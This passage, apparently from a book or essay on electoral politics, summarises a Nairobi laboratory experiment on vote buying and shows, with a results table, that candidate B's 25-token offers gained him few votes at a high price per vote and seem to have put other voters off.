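In *Vote buying and redistribution*, Guerra and Justesen (2022) ran an election experiment in Nairobi with 288 people, mostly from Kibera, a large informal settlement. More than a third said that someone from a political party had offered them something for their vote. Three quarters started with 100 tokens and the rest with 800. They voted for one of two computer-run candidates. Candidate A promised to divide a common fund equally. Candidate B first spent part of the fund on his campaign and promised to divide what was left, so everyone did at least as well under A.

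In half the sessions, B's campaign included offers of 25 tokens to randomly chosen poorer participants, who could keep the money however they voted. With open ballots, which let the researchers trace each vote, the results over two rounds were as follows.

| Participants in the open-ballot sessions with offers | Decisions | Votes for B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, accepted an offer | 34 | 13 | 38% |
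| Poorer, refused an offer | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Poorer, received no offer | 46 | 7 | 15% |
| Richer, received no offer | 36 | 10 | 28% |

Some of the gap between those who accepted and those who refused may be adverse selection rather than the effect of the money, because people who already leaned towards B had less reason to turn his money down. It is fairer to compare everyone who received an offer with the poorer participants who didn't, because chance alone decided who received one. B won 16 of the 62 votes cast by those with an offer, or 26 percent, and 15 percent of the votes cast by those without.

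On that comparison, the offers gained B between six and seven votes. He paid 850 tokens to the people who accepted, or about 130 for each extra vote, more than five times the price he had offered. The offers may have gained him even fewer votes, since a difference this small could be due to chance.

The offers also seem to have put other people off. Everyone knew that B was buying votes, though not from whom. Among the poorer participants without an offer, 26 percent voted for him in the first round and 4 percent in the second. Nobody who refused an offer in the second round voted for him. Over all the sessions, open and secret, his average share was 25 percent when he bought votes and 35 percent when he spent the same amount on other campaign expenses. In the regression on the open-ballot votes, however, vote buying had no statistically significant effect overall.

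A broker who pays people quietly might avoid some of this resentment, but the Devil's Menu can't because its rules have to be public. It also leaves whole districts with no more than a token payment, even though the people in them also vote.
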